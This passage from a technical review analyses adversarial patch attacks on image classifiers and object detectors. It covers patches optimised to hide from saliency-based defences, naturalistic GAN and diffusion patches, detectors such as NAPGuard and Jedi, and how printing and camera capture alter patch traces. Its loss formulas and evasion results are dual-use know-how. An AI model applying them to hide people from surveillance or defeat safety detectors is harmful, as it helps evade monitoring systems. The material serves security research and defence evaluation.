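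softplus(z) = (1/c) log(1 + e^(cz)), with c = 10

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while the slope of this curve rises gradually, from about 0.05 at z = −0.3 to 0.95 at z = 0.3, so the attacker can use the slope's derivative. They kept the real ReLU for computing the model's output.

With patches covering 7 percent of the image, the attack's average success rate across the four datasets fell from 99 to 4.9 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two terms conflict, since one increases the patch's influence and the other reduces it.

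Chen and colleagues limited the search because it took so much computation. They used 200 training images, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary patches, tried four values of β (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5), and averaged the saliency map over 5 noisy copies instead of 50. Even so, one patch for Places365 took about 18 days, and they estimated that their usual settings would have taken about 540 days. The 99 percent figure appears to be for the ordinary patches, so the smaller search, rather than the penalty, may explain some of the drop.

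Using only 5 copies also distorts the penalty. In the earlier example, a pixel's derivative is 2 + 10 cos(100x), where 2 is the true trend and the rest is ripple. The square of an average over n copies is about 2² + 50/n. With 50 copies that is 4 + 1, so the penalty mostly measures the trend. With 5 copies it is 4 + 10, so the attacker lowers the penalty mainly by removing ripples that the detector would average out anyway. Chen and colleagues checked that 5 copies still reveal all the salient features, but a map that is good enough to locate a patch can still be too noisy to optimise against.

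The penalty also asks for more than the attacker needs. It pushes the patch's saliency towards zero, whereas Jujutsu only cuts out a box around the highest point of the averaged map. A patch half as salient as the dog beside it would be outside that box if it were far enough from the dog. An attacker could instead penalise only the amount by which the patch exceeds the strongest natural feature:

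max(0, peak inside the patch − peak elsewhere)

Finally, Chen and colleagues stopped optimising a patch once it evaded the detection box. If they stopped before it reliably fooled the model, that too would lower the success rate.

### Influence without a derivative

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple function for which the derivative and the influence differ. Adapted to a patch, let a be the evidence that the patch supplies for the wrong label, and let the model's score for that label be

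s = 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

The score rises with a until a = 1 and then stays at 1. A patch with a = 5 gives a score of 1, and changing a slightly doesn't change the score, so the derivative is zero and a map of derivatives is blank at the patch. But the patch is responsible for the entire score, since removing it makes a = 0 and lowers the score from 1 to 0.

In this example the attacker hides the patch by making it stronger. At a = 0.5 the derivative is 1 and the patch shows up on the map. At a = 5 the patch has twice the effect on the score but doesn't show up. Low saliency therefore doesn't always mean low influence. Sundararajan and colleagues note that guided backpropagation, which Hayes used in digital watermarking, has the same fault.

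SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is strong enough to bring some copies below a = 1. If the noise shifts a with a standard deviation of 0.5, a copy would need a shift of eight standard deviations to fall below 1, which practically never happens. With a standard deviation of 2, about 2.3 percent of the copies fall below 1, so the average derivative is 0.023 instead of 0. A map averaged over 15 copies would still miss the patch completely about 70 percent of the time.

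Real networks are less extreme. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues gradually brightened ImageNet photographs from a plain baseline to the full image and tracked the correct label's raw score. On average, the score had completed 90 percent of its rise by 28 percent of the way to the full image for Inception v3, 38 percent for ResNet-50 and 49 percent for VGG-19. Beyond that point, the derivatives were still well above zero, but they were noisier and indicated less reliably which pixels mattered. These were clean photographs, so the results don't show how far a patch can push a network onto the flat part of the curve.

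For Grad-CAM, the answer depends on the network. ResNets and DenseNets average each of the last feature maps over its Z cells and add up the averages with fixed weights wₖ:

y = b + (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The derivative of y with respect to any cell of map k is wₖ/Z for every image, so the score can't flatten out as in the example. If Grad-CAM uses this last layer, its value at each cell before the ReLU step is exactly that cell's contribution to the score. VGG networks have further layers with ReLU units after the feature maps, so their scores can flatten out.

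Grad-CAM can still miss a patch in other ways. On a VGG network, it weights each feature map by the map's derivative, averaged over all the cells. Suppose a feature supports the wrong label in the 16 cells under the patch, where its derivative is 5, but counts slightly against that label in the other 180 cells, where its derivative is −0.5. The sum is 80 − 90 = −10, so the feature gets a negative weight and the ReLU step removes its heat, even under the patch. In any network, cells outside the patch can respond to it, because each late cell depends on a large part of the image, and the map then shows heat in the wrong place.

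A patch can also change the model's answer by lowering the original label's score. If the model scores "dog" at 10 and "toaster" at 3, a patch that lowers "dog" to 2 changes the answer to "toaster" without affecting the "toaster" score. Grad-CAM for "toaster" is therefore unlikely to highlight the patch. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises standard maps for depending on a single label's score and proposes a map based on the model's whole decision.

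### Patches that hide from Grad-CAM

Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty on heat to the usual patch loss, like Chou and colleagues, but they first divided the map by its total:

minimise (misclassification loss) + λ Σ Ĝ ⊙ m

Here Ĝ is the Grad-CAM map for the target label, scaled so that its values add up to 1, and m is the patch's mask. The penalty is the share of the map's total heat that falls on the patch. Reducing the heat by the same factor everywhere leaves this share unchanged, so the attacker has to move heat off the patch.

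Each image had its own optimised 64×64 patch, placed in one of the top corners, and a randomly chosen target label. The patch covered 8.2 percent of the image, so it would have 8.2 percent of the heat on a uniform map. The VGG-19 test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. GAIN, a version of VGG-19 trained specifically to produce accurate Grad-CAM maps, was tested on Pascal VOC with the least likely label as the target. All figures are percentages.

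| Network | Success, ordinary patch | Heat on ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch | Heat on hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 100 | 61.9 | 90.3 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9 | 71.3 | 93.6 | 5.3 |
| GAIN | 94.3 | 37.9 | 94.7 | 3.2 |

Hiding the patch from the saliency map lowered the attack's success rate by 22 points on VGG-19 and by 6 to 10 points on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, but did not lower it on GAIN. When any wrong label counted as success, ordinary and hidden patches both changed VGG-19's label on more than 99.9 percent of images. In that test, hiding reduced the patch's share of the map's heat from 50.9 to 2.6 percent.

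A patch with almost no heat might leave a suspicious cold spot on the map, so Subramanya and colleagues made another version that sat in the top left corner and encouraged heat in the top right. It succeeded 83.5 percent of the time, with 15 percent of the heat on the patch. This version was less well hidden but produced a more even map.

They also trained universal patches to hide from GAIN, one for each of the 20 labels in Pascal VOC, and tested them on new images. These patches succeeded 93.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 98.8 percent for ordinary patches, which were not trained to hide. The largest drop was for "cow", from 100 to 34.3 percent. None of the hidden patches had more than 3.7 percent of the heat, but for "bus" and "potted plant" even the ordinary patches had at most 1.1 percent.

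Karmon and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2018. They pasted 28 universal patches, each covering 2 percent of the image, into the corner of 100 photographs. They changed the whole image step by step to undo the misclassification and recorded where the changes were largest. The 42×42 region with the largest changes overlapped the patch in 0.1 to 5.4 percent of cases, depending on the method. A region placed at random would overlap it about 2.7 percent of the time, so this kind of map was almost useless for finding those patches.

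Subramanya and colleagues' patches were easier to find with an occlusion map, which measures influence directly by recording how much the label's score falls when a small black box covers each part of the image. On GAIN, ordinary patches had 80.4 percent of the heat on this map, and patches optimised to hide from Grad-CAM had 31.6 percent. The optimised patches still had about five times as much heat per pixel as the rest of the image. But the attack hadn't targeted occlusion maps, and an attacker who did might lower the patches' share of the heat further. A small box may also cover too little of a patch to stop it from working.

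### Do these results contradict SentiNet's?

The gap between 10 percent and 78 percent or more comes partly from scoring. Chou and colleagues counted attacks that met both aims at once, while Subramanya and colleagues report average success and average heat separately. Their averages still set a minimum for the share of attacks that met both aims. If the average share of heat on VGG-19 patches is 6.8 percent, at most 13.6 percent of the patches can have half or more of the heat. Since at least 78 percent of the attacks produced the target label, at least 64 percent must have done so with less than half of the heat on the patch.

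However, SentiNet's mask may still cover most of a patch that holds less than half of the heat. On a fairly even map, most of the image, including the patch, scores above 15 percent of the maximum and falls inside the mask. SentiNet might then find the patch by subtracting the masks of other labels, or it might transplant such a large region that its noise control makes the image look harmless. Subramanya and colleagues didn't run their patches through SentiNet, so neither outcome is certain.

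Patch size may also matter. SentiNet's main test used patches covering about a quarter of the image, and its adaptive test presumably did too. Such a patch has three times as many pixels to optimise as a 64×64 patch, which should help the attacker. But it also covers 49 of the 196 cells in a 14×14 map instead of 16, which leaves fewer cells outside the patch where the attacker could shift the heat.

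The most important difference is that most of Subramanya and colleagues' patches weren't universal. Each had to work on only one image, so it may pass the transplant test even if the detector locates it. The 20 universal patches are the relevant ones for SentiNet, and they performed about as well as the others. They had an easier task than Chou and colleagues' patches, though, with 20 labels instead of 1,000 and a fixed position in the corner. The fixed position wouldn't necessarily protect them from SentiNet, which pastes a region in its original position. Jujutsu moves the region, so such a patch might stop working and escape detection.

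The experiments therefore don't directly contradict each other, but Subramanya and colleagues' results undermine the conclusion Chou and colleagues drew from theirs. A patch can lose nearly all its Grad-CAM heat and remain effective, in at least one setting even on new images. The loss is the most likely reason the results differ, since dividing by the total heat rewards the attacker for moving heat elsewhere. Rerunning SentiNet's adaptive test with only that change would show whether this is right.

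### Later attacks and defences

Patches made to be invisible to people can also score low on a saliency map. Dutta and Zhang (2025) did not penalise saliency, yet the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside their patch in about 70 percent of images, averaged over four networks.

This doesn't fully explain why their patches nearly always beat Jujutsu. On ResNet-50, the network in that test, the hottest point was on the patch 46 percent of the time, yet the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. Even allowing for the difference between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, many of the patches probably escaped detection because they didn't work on other images.

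The digital watermarking defence is a cleaner test of whether a patch can hide, because it has no transplant step. Dutta and Zhang's patches succeeded against it 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent for LaVAN and 1.4 percent for Brown's universal patch. An attacker no longer needs to scatter pixels over the image to get past the defence.

Hiding from a saliency map is even easier for an attacker who can alter the model. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained a classifier to give a chosen label whenever a small trigger appeared, while keeping the saliency map it would have produced without the trigger. SentiNet's mask then had almost no overlap with the trigger, compared with 65 percent for an ordinary backdoor. A classifier trained on SentiNet's two measurements distinguished attacked images from clean ones with at least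 97 percent accuracy for the ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4 percent for the disguised one, where guessing would give 50 percent. This matters for SentiNet, which Chou and colleagues also designed to catch backdoors, but it doesn't show what a patch can do to an unaltered model.

Newer defences still depend on explanations of the model's output without testing whether an attacker can manipulate those explanations. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) covers the pixels associated with the concepts that most influence the prediction and reports higher accuracy than PatchCleanser, a leading defence with a mathematical guarantee. It leaves attacks on the explanation to future work.

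## Patches that look like ordinary pictures

A patch that doesn't stand out on a saliency map can still look like coloured static, which a detector based on gradients, entropy or frequency content may pick up. The attacks on those detectors mostly removed one trace at a time, by smoothing the patch, merging its colours or matching its spectrum to the background. To make a naturalistic patch, the attacker instead searches only among pictures that resemble photographs or drawings for one that fools the model, so the patch's pixel statistics should be close to those of an ordinary picture.

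Most naturalistic patches are designed to hide people from object detectors. They are usually weaker than unconstrained patches but often get past defences trained on older patches. It is less clear how much of the pixel traces they remove, because the published results for Jedi conflict.

### Searching a generator's inputs

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, made their patches with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, the GAN's other half is trained to distinguish these pictures from real ones, which makes the generator's pictures more realistic. Their main generator, BigGAN, takes 120 numbers and a label such as "dog" and produces a 128×128 colour picture. The attacker adjusts only the 120 numbers, rather than the picture's 49,152 pixel values.

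The search starts from a random list z, which gives an ordinary picture of a dog, G(z). Each step then works as follows:

1. Paste G(z) onto the clothing of every person in a small batch of photographs.
2. Run the object detector and find the box it most confidently labels as a person in each photograph.
3. Compute how that confidence would change if each of the 120 numbers changed slightly, working backwards through the object detector and then the generator.
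4. Adjust the numbers to lower the confidence, and clip each one to between −τ and τ.

The attacker minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ (oᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ) + 0.1 · TV(G(z))

where N is the number of photographs, oᵢⱼ is the object detector's confidence that box j in photograph i contains any object, and cᵢⱼ is the probability that the object is a person. TV is the total variation penalty.

The inputs are clipped because the generator was trained on inputs drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and inputs far from zero tend to give distorted pictures. A larger τ therefore allows a stronger but stranger patch. Hu and colleagues normally set τ to 50, a very loose limit, since numbers drawn from that bell curve almost never go beyond 4 or 5.

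### Which traces should disappear

None of this measures entropy or frequency content, and only the total variation term acts on the image gradient directly. The traces should still fade, because the generator mostly produces pictures with the smooth shading, limited detail and connected shapes of photographs. A convincing picture of a dog should have normal gradients, entropy and frequency content.

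"Normal" here means normal for a photograph of a dog, which may still stand out on a plain shirt. Fur can contain a wide range of grey values and many small edges. Shrinking the picture also makes its brightness gradients steeper. If a 128-pixel picture shrinks to 40 pixels, a smooth change in brightness spans less than a third as many pixels, so neighbouring pixels differ about three times as much. The picture is also unrelated to the clothing around it, which is one of the two properties PAD uses to detect patches. Unlike Ji and colleagues' spectrum-matching attack, Hu and colleagues' loss does not compare the patch with its surroundings.

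### Patches from diffusion models

In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes pictures from a written description. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, so it can make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

The attacker first generates a picture from a prompt. At each step of the search, the attacker mixes the current patch P with random noise z,

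xₜ = √āₜ · P + √(1 − āₜ) · z

where āₜ sets how much of the patch remains at noise level t. The diffusion model then removes the noise in three steps, guided by the same prompt. The attacker pastes the cleaned picture onto people, measures the object detector's confidence and uses the derivatives to update P. Because the model redraws the patch every time, changes that don't fit the prompt tend to disappear.

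Lin and colleagues found that 40 to 60 percent of the maximum noise level worked best. Less noise changed the picture too little to give the search new directions, and with more, almost none of the derivative reached the patch. When they dropped the prompt after the first picture, the patch stopped looking natural but became only slightly stronger, with average precision for people on one object detector falling from 8.45 to 8.21 percent.

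*Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also searches the compressed images inside a diffusion model. More recent methods give the attacker more control over how the patch looks. BadPatch, described in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), finds the diffusion inputs that reproduce an existing image, then alters them inside a mask so that the patch keeps the attacker's chosen style.

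Other attacks use diffusion only to disguise a finished patch. In *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*, Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026) did this with noise designed to fool face recognition, and added smoothing and a brightness correction. They detected the patches by comparing compact fingerprints of the image before and after the attack. This requires the clean original, which a defender who receives a single photograph doesn't have.

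### What the natural look costs

The table compares patches on the INRIA pedestrian photographs by average precision for people, in percent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Each object detector's output on clean images counts as 100. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published the unconstrained patch in 2019, and the grey square shows the effect of simply covering part of a person.

| Object detector | Grey square | GAN patch | Diffusion patch | Unconstrained patch |
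|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

Only the YOLOv2 row is a fair comparison. The GAN and diffusion patches were made separately for each object detector, but every row uses the same unconstrained patch, which was made for YOLOv2. The unconstrained patch still outperformed the GAN patch in every row and did slightly worse than the diffusion patch in only two.

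On YOLOv2, the unconstrained patch lowered average precision by 70.5 points compared with the grey square, and the GAN patch by 60.6 points, so making the patch look natural reduced its effect by about a seventh. The reduction was larger when the attacker didn't know which model the patch would be used against. Across nine object detectors, average precision was 19.9 percent with the unconstrained patch and 41.2 percent with a diffusion patch made for YOLOv2. Training a diffusion patch on all nine lowered this only to 32.4 percent.

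Later work found that making a patch look natural weakened it much more than earlier work had. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues measured a clean average precision of 92.7 percent over 11 object detectors. It fell to 33.9 percent under Thys's type of patch, 73.5 percent under a GAN patch and 71.2 percent under a diffusion patch, so the naturalistic patches did about a third as much damage. The researchers used a single dog picture for each method and a more varied set of photographs, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

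Hu and colleagues consider it inevitable that a patch loses some strength when it is made to look natural. Object detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore the variation in them, so a more natural patch is closer to something the detector already ignores. The group made five patches with inputs of different sizes and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The less natural patches were stronger.

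The choice of picture also matters. On YOLOv4-tiny, average precision was 8.7 percent with a dog patch and 25.2 percent with a peacock patch. It was between 34 and 40 percent with anime faces, but these came from a different generator, which has 512 input numbers instead of 120.

A small set of possible pictures also makes it harder to find one that works under varied conditions. When Hu and colleagues trained and tested a patch with rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering together, the detector's average precision was 60.4 percent. That was not much better for the attacker than the result for a plain grey square under easier conditions. They suspected that the generator's inputs were too limited. *DAP* (2023) instead optimises the pixels directly, aiming for a natural-looking patch that still works on people who move.

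Enlarging the patch can restore the attack's strength. In another test by Hu and colleagues, increasing the patch's scale from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the detector's average precision from 17.3 to 1.6 percent.

A patch that is weaker against an undefended detector can be the better choice for an attacker once there is a defence. Lin and colleagues tested three patches against Segment and Complete (SAC), which uses a trained segmentation network to find patches. SAC raised YOLOv2's average precision from 2.7 to 24.5 percent with the unconstrained patch and from 12.1 to 16.3 percent with the GAN patch, but left it at 11.6 percent with the diffusion patch. The researchers suggest SAC failed because it was trained only on noisy patches.

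### Jedi's two results

Jedi, which looks for high local entropy, seems a harder test because it doesn't learn what a patch looks like from noisy examples. Tarchoun and colleagues tried it on Hu's patches in 2023 and concluded that it handled them about as well as ordinary patches, with a recovery rate of up to 76 percent, while Hu's patches considerably weakened local gradient smoothing. But their localisation results for INRIA seem to show the opposite.

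| Result with naturalistic patches | Jedi | Local gradient smoothing | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, best case | 76% | lower | Share of successful attacks whose damage the defence undid |
| Detection rate on INRIA | 38.8% | 73.1% | Share of all patches for which the mask had an IoU above 0.5 |

The figures probably come from different photographs as well. Tarchoun and colleagues ran the recovery test on INRIA and on CASIA, which consists of indoor recordings. The scale of their INRIA chart has no mark above 40 percent, so the 76 percent must be from CASIA. Jedi also did much better indoors against ordinary patches.

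A defence can score well on locating a patch and badly on disarming it, or the reverse. A mask that covers only 45 percent of a patch counts as a miss but may still disarm it. Local gradient smoothing can find the whole patch but leave much of it visible, because it only partly darkens pixels with low scores.

This explains how both results can be true, but Jedi's localisation on INRIA is still poor. Tarchoun and colleagues say that Jedi detects 90 percent of patches on average, but that figure covers only the other three tests in the same set of results. Including INRIA lowers it to 78 percent. The INRIA result may also be mislabelled, since their description of the experiments pairs INRIA with the ordinary hiding patch. In that case, the 38.8 percent would show that Jedi performs poorly on outdoor scenes, and there would be no localisation result for naturalistic patches.

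Tarchoun and colleagues suggest that patches may need high entropy even when they look natural, and they later tested this idea with the low-entropy attack. The recovery results are weak evidence for it, because many ordinary photographs also have high entropy. A detailed picture of a dog might trigger Jedi before any optimisation. Running Jedi on the generator's starting picture would show how much entropy the attack adds.

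The results also apply only to object detectors. Hu's method fooled classifiers at most 8 percent of the time, so Tarchoun and colleagues left out the classifier tests. Hiding a person from a detector may be easier because the patch sits on the person and only has to lower one score.

### NAPGuard

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a detector specifically for naturalistic patches. They retrained the object detector YOLOv5 to recognise only patches. They started from the idea that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its high-frequency content, and that this content resembles the surroundings more closely in naturalistic patches than in others.

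They therefore trained the detector on a sharpened copy of each image as well as the original:

G(x) = x − ∇²x

Here ∇²x, the Laplacian, is the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. If a pixel has a value of 100 and its neighbours have values of 90, the Laplacian is −40 and the sharpened pixel is 140. Sharpening strengthens fine detail everywhere, so the patch stands out less from the background and the detector has to learn subtler differences. The training loss is

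(1 − α) L(x) + α L(G(x)) + β ‖F(x) − F(G(x))‖²

where L is the usual detection loss, F is the network's internal features, α is 0.4 and β is 10. The last term rewards the network for responding to both versions in the same way.

When the detector runs, a second step blurs parts of the image thought to contain natural features. It removes the highest spatial frequencies from the image and selects the pixels whose filtered values exceed the mean by two standard deviations.

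Wu and colleagues collected 9,266 images with 25 different patches, including 15 naturalistic ones, and used 5,617 of the images for training. The next table gives the average precision, in percent, for detecting the patches, not the people. The cloak is an unconstrained patch for clothing.

| Patch | Plain YOLOv5 | With sharpening | With blurring | NAPGuard (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 68.0 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 88.3 |
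| Diffusion | 54.5 | 98.6 | 57.9 | 98.7 |
| Cartoon | 36.2 | 86.1 | 36.0 | 86.1 |
| Cloak | 59.9 | 91.2 | 60.2 | 92.2 |

NAPGuard averaged 91.0 percent on the three naturalistic patch types, while local gradient smoothing averaged 5.0 percent. Local gradient smoothing also reached only 3 to 13 percent on unconstrained patches, so its failure on naturalistic patches had little to do with their natural appearance.

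Nearly all of NAPGuard's improvement came from the sharpened training images. The blurring probably did little because it selects unusually bright areas, such as sky or a white shirt, whether or not they contain natural features. This happens because removing high frequencies leaves the image's brightness in place. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps areas with strong fine detail and blurs everything else. The result was almost the same, at 77.20 percent across all patches compared with 77.19 percent.

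Sharpening improved results on the cloak by 31 points, but this doesn't prove that high frequencies make naturalistic patches hard to detect. Any change that makes training images more varied might have helped, and Wu and colleagues didn't compare sharpening with, for example, random changes in contrast.

NAPGuard did less well in later tests. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested it on patches from the paper's own attack. Average precision was 99.5 percent on INRIA but only 43 to 58 percent on four other datasets, where NAPGuard often missed the patch or drew boxes that were too small. Zheng and colleagues also weakened the defence with an adaptive attack that added NAPGuard's output to the loss.

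### High frequencies or unfamiliar pictures?

Zheng and colleagues found that naturalistic and other patches had very similar frequency histograms, so they reject the high-frequency explanation. They argue that the difficulty comes from the data distribution, because naturalistic patches look different from the mostly similar patches that defences learn from.

They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which runs two sets of images through a trained network and compares the features it produces:

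d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is small when the sets are similar. For patches made to fool Faster R-CNN, the three unconstrained types were 57 to 75 from each other. The two naturalistic types were 149 to 173 from the unconstrained types and 138 from each other.

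The naturalistic patches were also further from the clean photographs (156 to 159) than the unconstrained patches were (91 to 127). By this measure, they differ from both ordinary scenes and the patches that defences usually learn from, so they don't escape detection by blending in with the scenes.

The results for individual defences mostly fit this account. Naturalistic patches do less damage, so a defence has less to repair, and raw gains in average precision understate how well it works. The table therefore gives the approximate percentage of the damage that each defence undid, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' figures, counting a return to the clean average of 92.7 as full repair.

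| Defence | How it recognises patches | Unconstrained patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | trained on patches | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Ad-YOLO | trained on patches | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| NAPGuard | trained on patches | 69 | 40 | 13 |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 30 | −31 | 4 |
| NutNet | trained to rebuild clean images | 65 | 37 | 47 |
| PAD | compares regions of the same image | 59 | 50 | 62 |

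The three defences trained on patches did far worse against naturalistic ones. PAD, which needs no training on patches, did about as well against the diffusion patch as against the unconstrained one. DIFFender made the damage from the GAN patch worse. It uses a diffusion model to locate the parts of an image that look wrong, and this method may well miss a patch that looks like an ordinary picture of a dog.

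A repeating texture made for YOLOv2, an exception among the unconstrained patches, supports the same explanation. It doesn't look natural, but it was unusually far from the other patches and also got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. With NAPGuard in place, average precision for people was 47.5 percent under this texture and 72.9 percent under a more typical patch.

Wu and colleagues trained NAPGuard on a collection that includes three diffusion patches, and it found diffusion patches almost perfectly in their test. Zheng and colleagues trained it on the same collection and tested it on a patch that shows a Pomeranian and was made with the same attack method. Its masks had a pooled IoU of only 35 percent. If a different picture is enough to cause such a drop, an attacker may only need to change the prompt to make a patch that NAPGuard detects poorly.

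Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences on their larger collection of up to 94 patch types. Under diffusion patches, average precision for detecting people rose from 71.4 to 85.7 percent with NAPGuard and from 68.5 to 76.5 percent with SAC. Results also improved on two kinds of clothing patch left out of the training set. On one of them, SAC's result rose from 4.2 to 71.3 percent.

This is good evidence that the variety of training data matters, but it doesn't rule out a role for high frequencies, since a retrained network may also have learned to use them better. Both left-out patches were unconstrained, and the retrained defences had already seen examples from the GAN and diffusion methods, so their results don't show how well they would detect a naturalistic patch from a new method.

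## What printing and filming do to the traces

Most of the patches described so far were inserted digitally into image files. A printed patch passes through a printer, a lens, a sensor and usually a compression program, all of which change the pixels that a detector measures. Shrinking and blurring remove a patch's finest detail, but the model doesn't receive that detail either, and coarser shapes can have steeper gradients than they had in the file. Detectors still found most printed patches in the early tests, but the attackers in those tests did not account for the detector.

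### From the file to the frame

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The average chroma, which measures how far a colour is from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. Smaller contrasts between colours reduce the gradients. Several colours in the file can also come out the same on paper, which lowers entropy. A uniform loss of contrast doesn't change the share of energy in each frequency band, because it weakens all frequencies equally.

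Dim light also weakens the traces. Halving the brightness of every pixel halves the gradients and lowers entropy by at most 1 bit, since half as many grey values remain. Local gradient smoothing rescales its scores, so it tolerates a change of light over the whole scene, but not a shadow that falls only on the patch. Glare on glossy paper hides the pattern beneath it and can raise the maximum gradient used in that rescaling.

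Distance matters more. A patch of width L at distance d covers

w = fL / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated aerial camera, f is 711, so a 2-metre patch seen from 40 metres is about 36 pixels wide. Their patch file is 256 pixels wide, so each camera pixel averages about 7 file pixels in each direction.

Suppose a file 300 pixels wide spans 60 pixels of the frame, so that each camera pixel averages a 5×5 block of file pixels. In a checkerboard that alternates black and white at every pixel, each block has 13 pixels of one colour and 12 of the other. The camera records greys of 133 and 122, which is almost a flat grey. Squares 20 pixels wide shrink to 4 pixels wide but stay fully black and white. The table gives the mean gradient and the entropy before and after shrinking, without blur or noise.

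| Pattern in the file | Gradient in file | Gradient in frame | Entropy in file | Entropy in frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-pixel squares | 361 | 14 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5-pixel squares | 96 | 361 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 20-pixel squares | 25 | 118 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Random noise | 130 | 26 | nearly 8 bits | about 5.9 bits |

Shrinking removes four-fifths of the gradient from random noise but only about a quarter of its entropy. It raises the gradient of the 20-pixel squares nearly fivefold, because their edges are now closer together. Local gradient smoothing would leave these squares unchanged in the file, where no window scores above its threshold of 0.1, but would darken them in the frame, where windows average about 0.33. The 5-pixel squares have the steepest gradient in the frame, but only if they line up with the camera's pixels, because a sideways shift of half a pixel turns them grey.

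Lens blur also removes fine detail first. If the blur is Gaussian with a width of σ pixels, a wave that repeats every P pixels keeps this share of its strength:

exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves less than 1 percent of the contrast in a sinusoidal pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, 29 percent if it repeats every 4 pixels and 73 percent if it repeats every 8. Where edges are far apart, blur hardly changes the mean gradient of a window, because it spreads each jump from black to white over several pixels and the smaller steps still add up to 255.

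The sensor can turn very fine patterns into coarser ones. For example, stripes that repeat every 1.2 pixels come out as faint stripes that repeat every 6 pixels. Sensor noise raises the entropy of plain surfaces, which makes a high-entropy patch stand out less. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine colour contrasts. Video compression weakens them further because it usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Like JPEG, video compression also removes faint fine detail and leaves strong patterns mostly intact.

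The last step is resizing. A square patch that covers 2 percent of a 12-megapixel photograph is about 490 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the photograph to 416×416 pixels for an object detector, the patch is only about 59 pixels wide. A patch detector that examines the full photograph can measure detail that never reaches the object detector. But an attacker can blur that detail out of the file beforehand with almost no loss in the attack's effectiveness.

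Distance also weakens the attack itself. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the patch caused a segmentation model (which labels every pixel) to miss the vehicle in 69 percent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. So when a patch detector works on the same small image as the model, most of the detail it lacks is also unavailable to the model.

### Penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours

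Attackers who plan to print a patch usually optimise it over random changes of size, angle and light. They often add two penalties to the loss as well, which *AdvScene* (2026) lists among the common ways to keep a patch smooth and printable. The first is total variation:

TV(P) = Σ √( (P(i+1, j) − P(i, j))² + (P(i, j+1) − P(i, j))² )

where P(i, j) is the value of the patch at pixel (i, j). *DAP* justifies the penalty partly on the grounds that cameras may not capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels. Each term in the sum is the image gradient at one pixel, computed with forward differences, so the penalty lowers exactly what local gradient smoothing measures. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides the sum by the number of pixels, which keeps the penalty comparable between small and large patches.

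The second penalty is the non-printability score. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used it in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) in this form:

NPS(P) = Σ min over c in C of |p − c|

The sum runs over the patch's pixels p, and C is a list of colours that a printer can produce. If the printable greys are 40, 130 and 220, a pixel of 255 adds 35 to the score and a pixel of 130 adds nothing. Attackers normally use a generic list. Shrestha and colleagues instead used colours they measured on their own printer, which made the patch stronger against three of six standard segmentation models and weaker against two of four object detectors.

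The non-printability score pulls pixels towards a short list of colours, which limits entropy much as the low-entropy attack on Jedi does. With lists of 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 colours, Shrestha and colleagues' attack succeeded 11.0, 11.9, 15.1, 10.7 and 12.6 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 0.1 percent for an unoptimised design of the same size. Although the patches could also use a few colours from that design, the lack of a trend with list size is modest evidence against the idea that a universal patch needs high entropy. The evidence is only modest because the success rates were low and came from one model. The camera also mixes neighbouring colours, so entropy may be higher in the frame than in the file.

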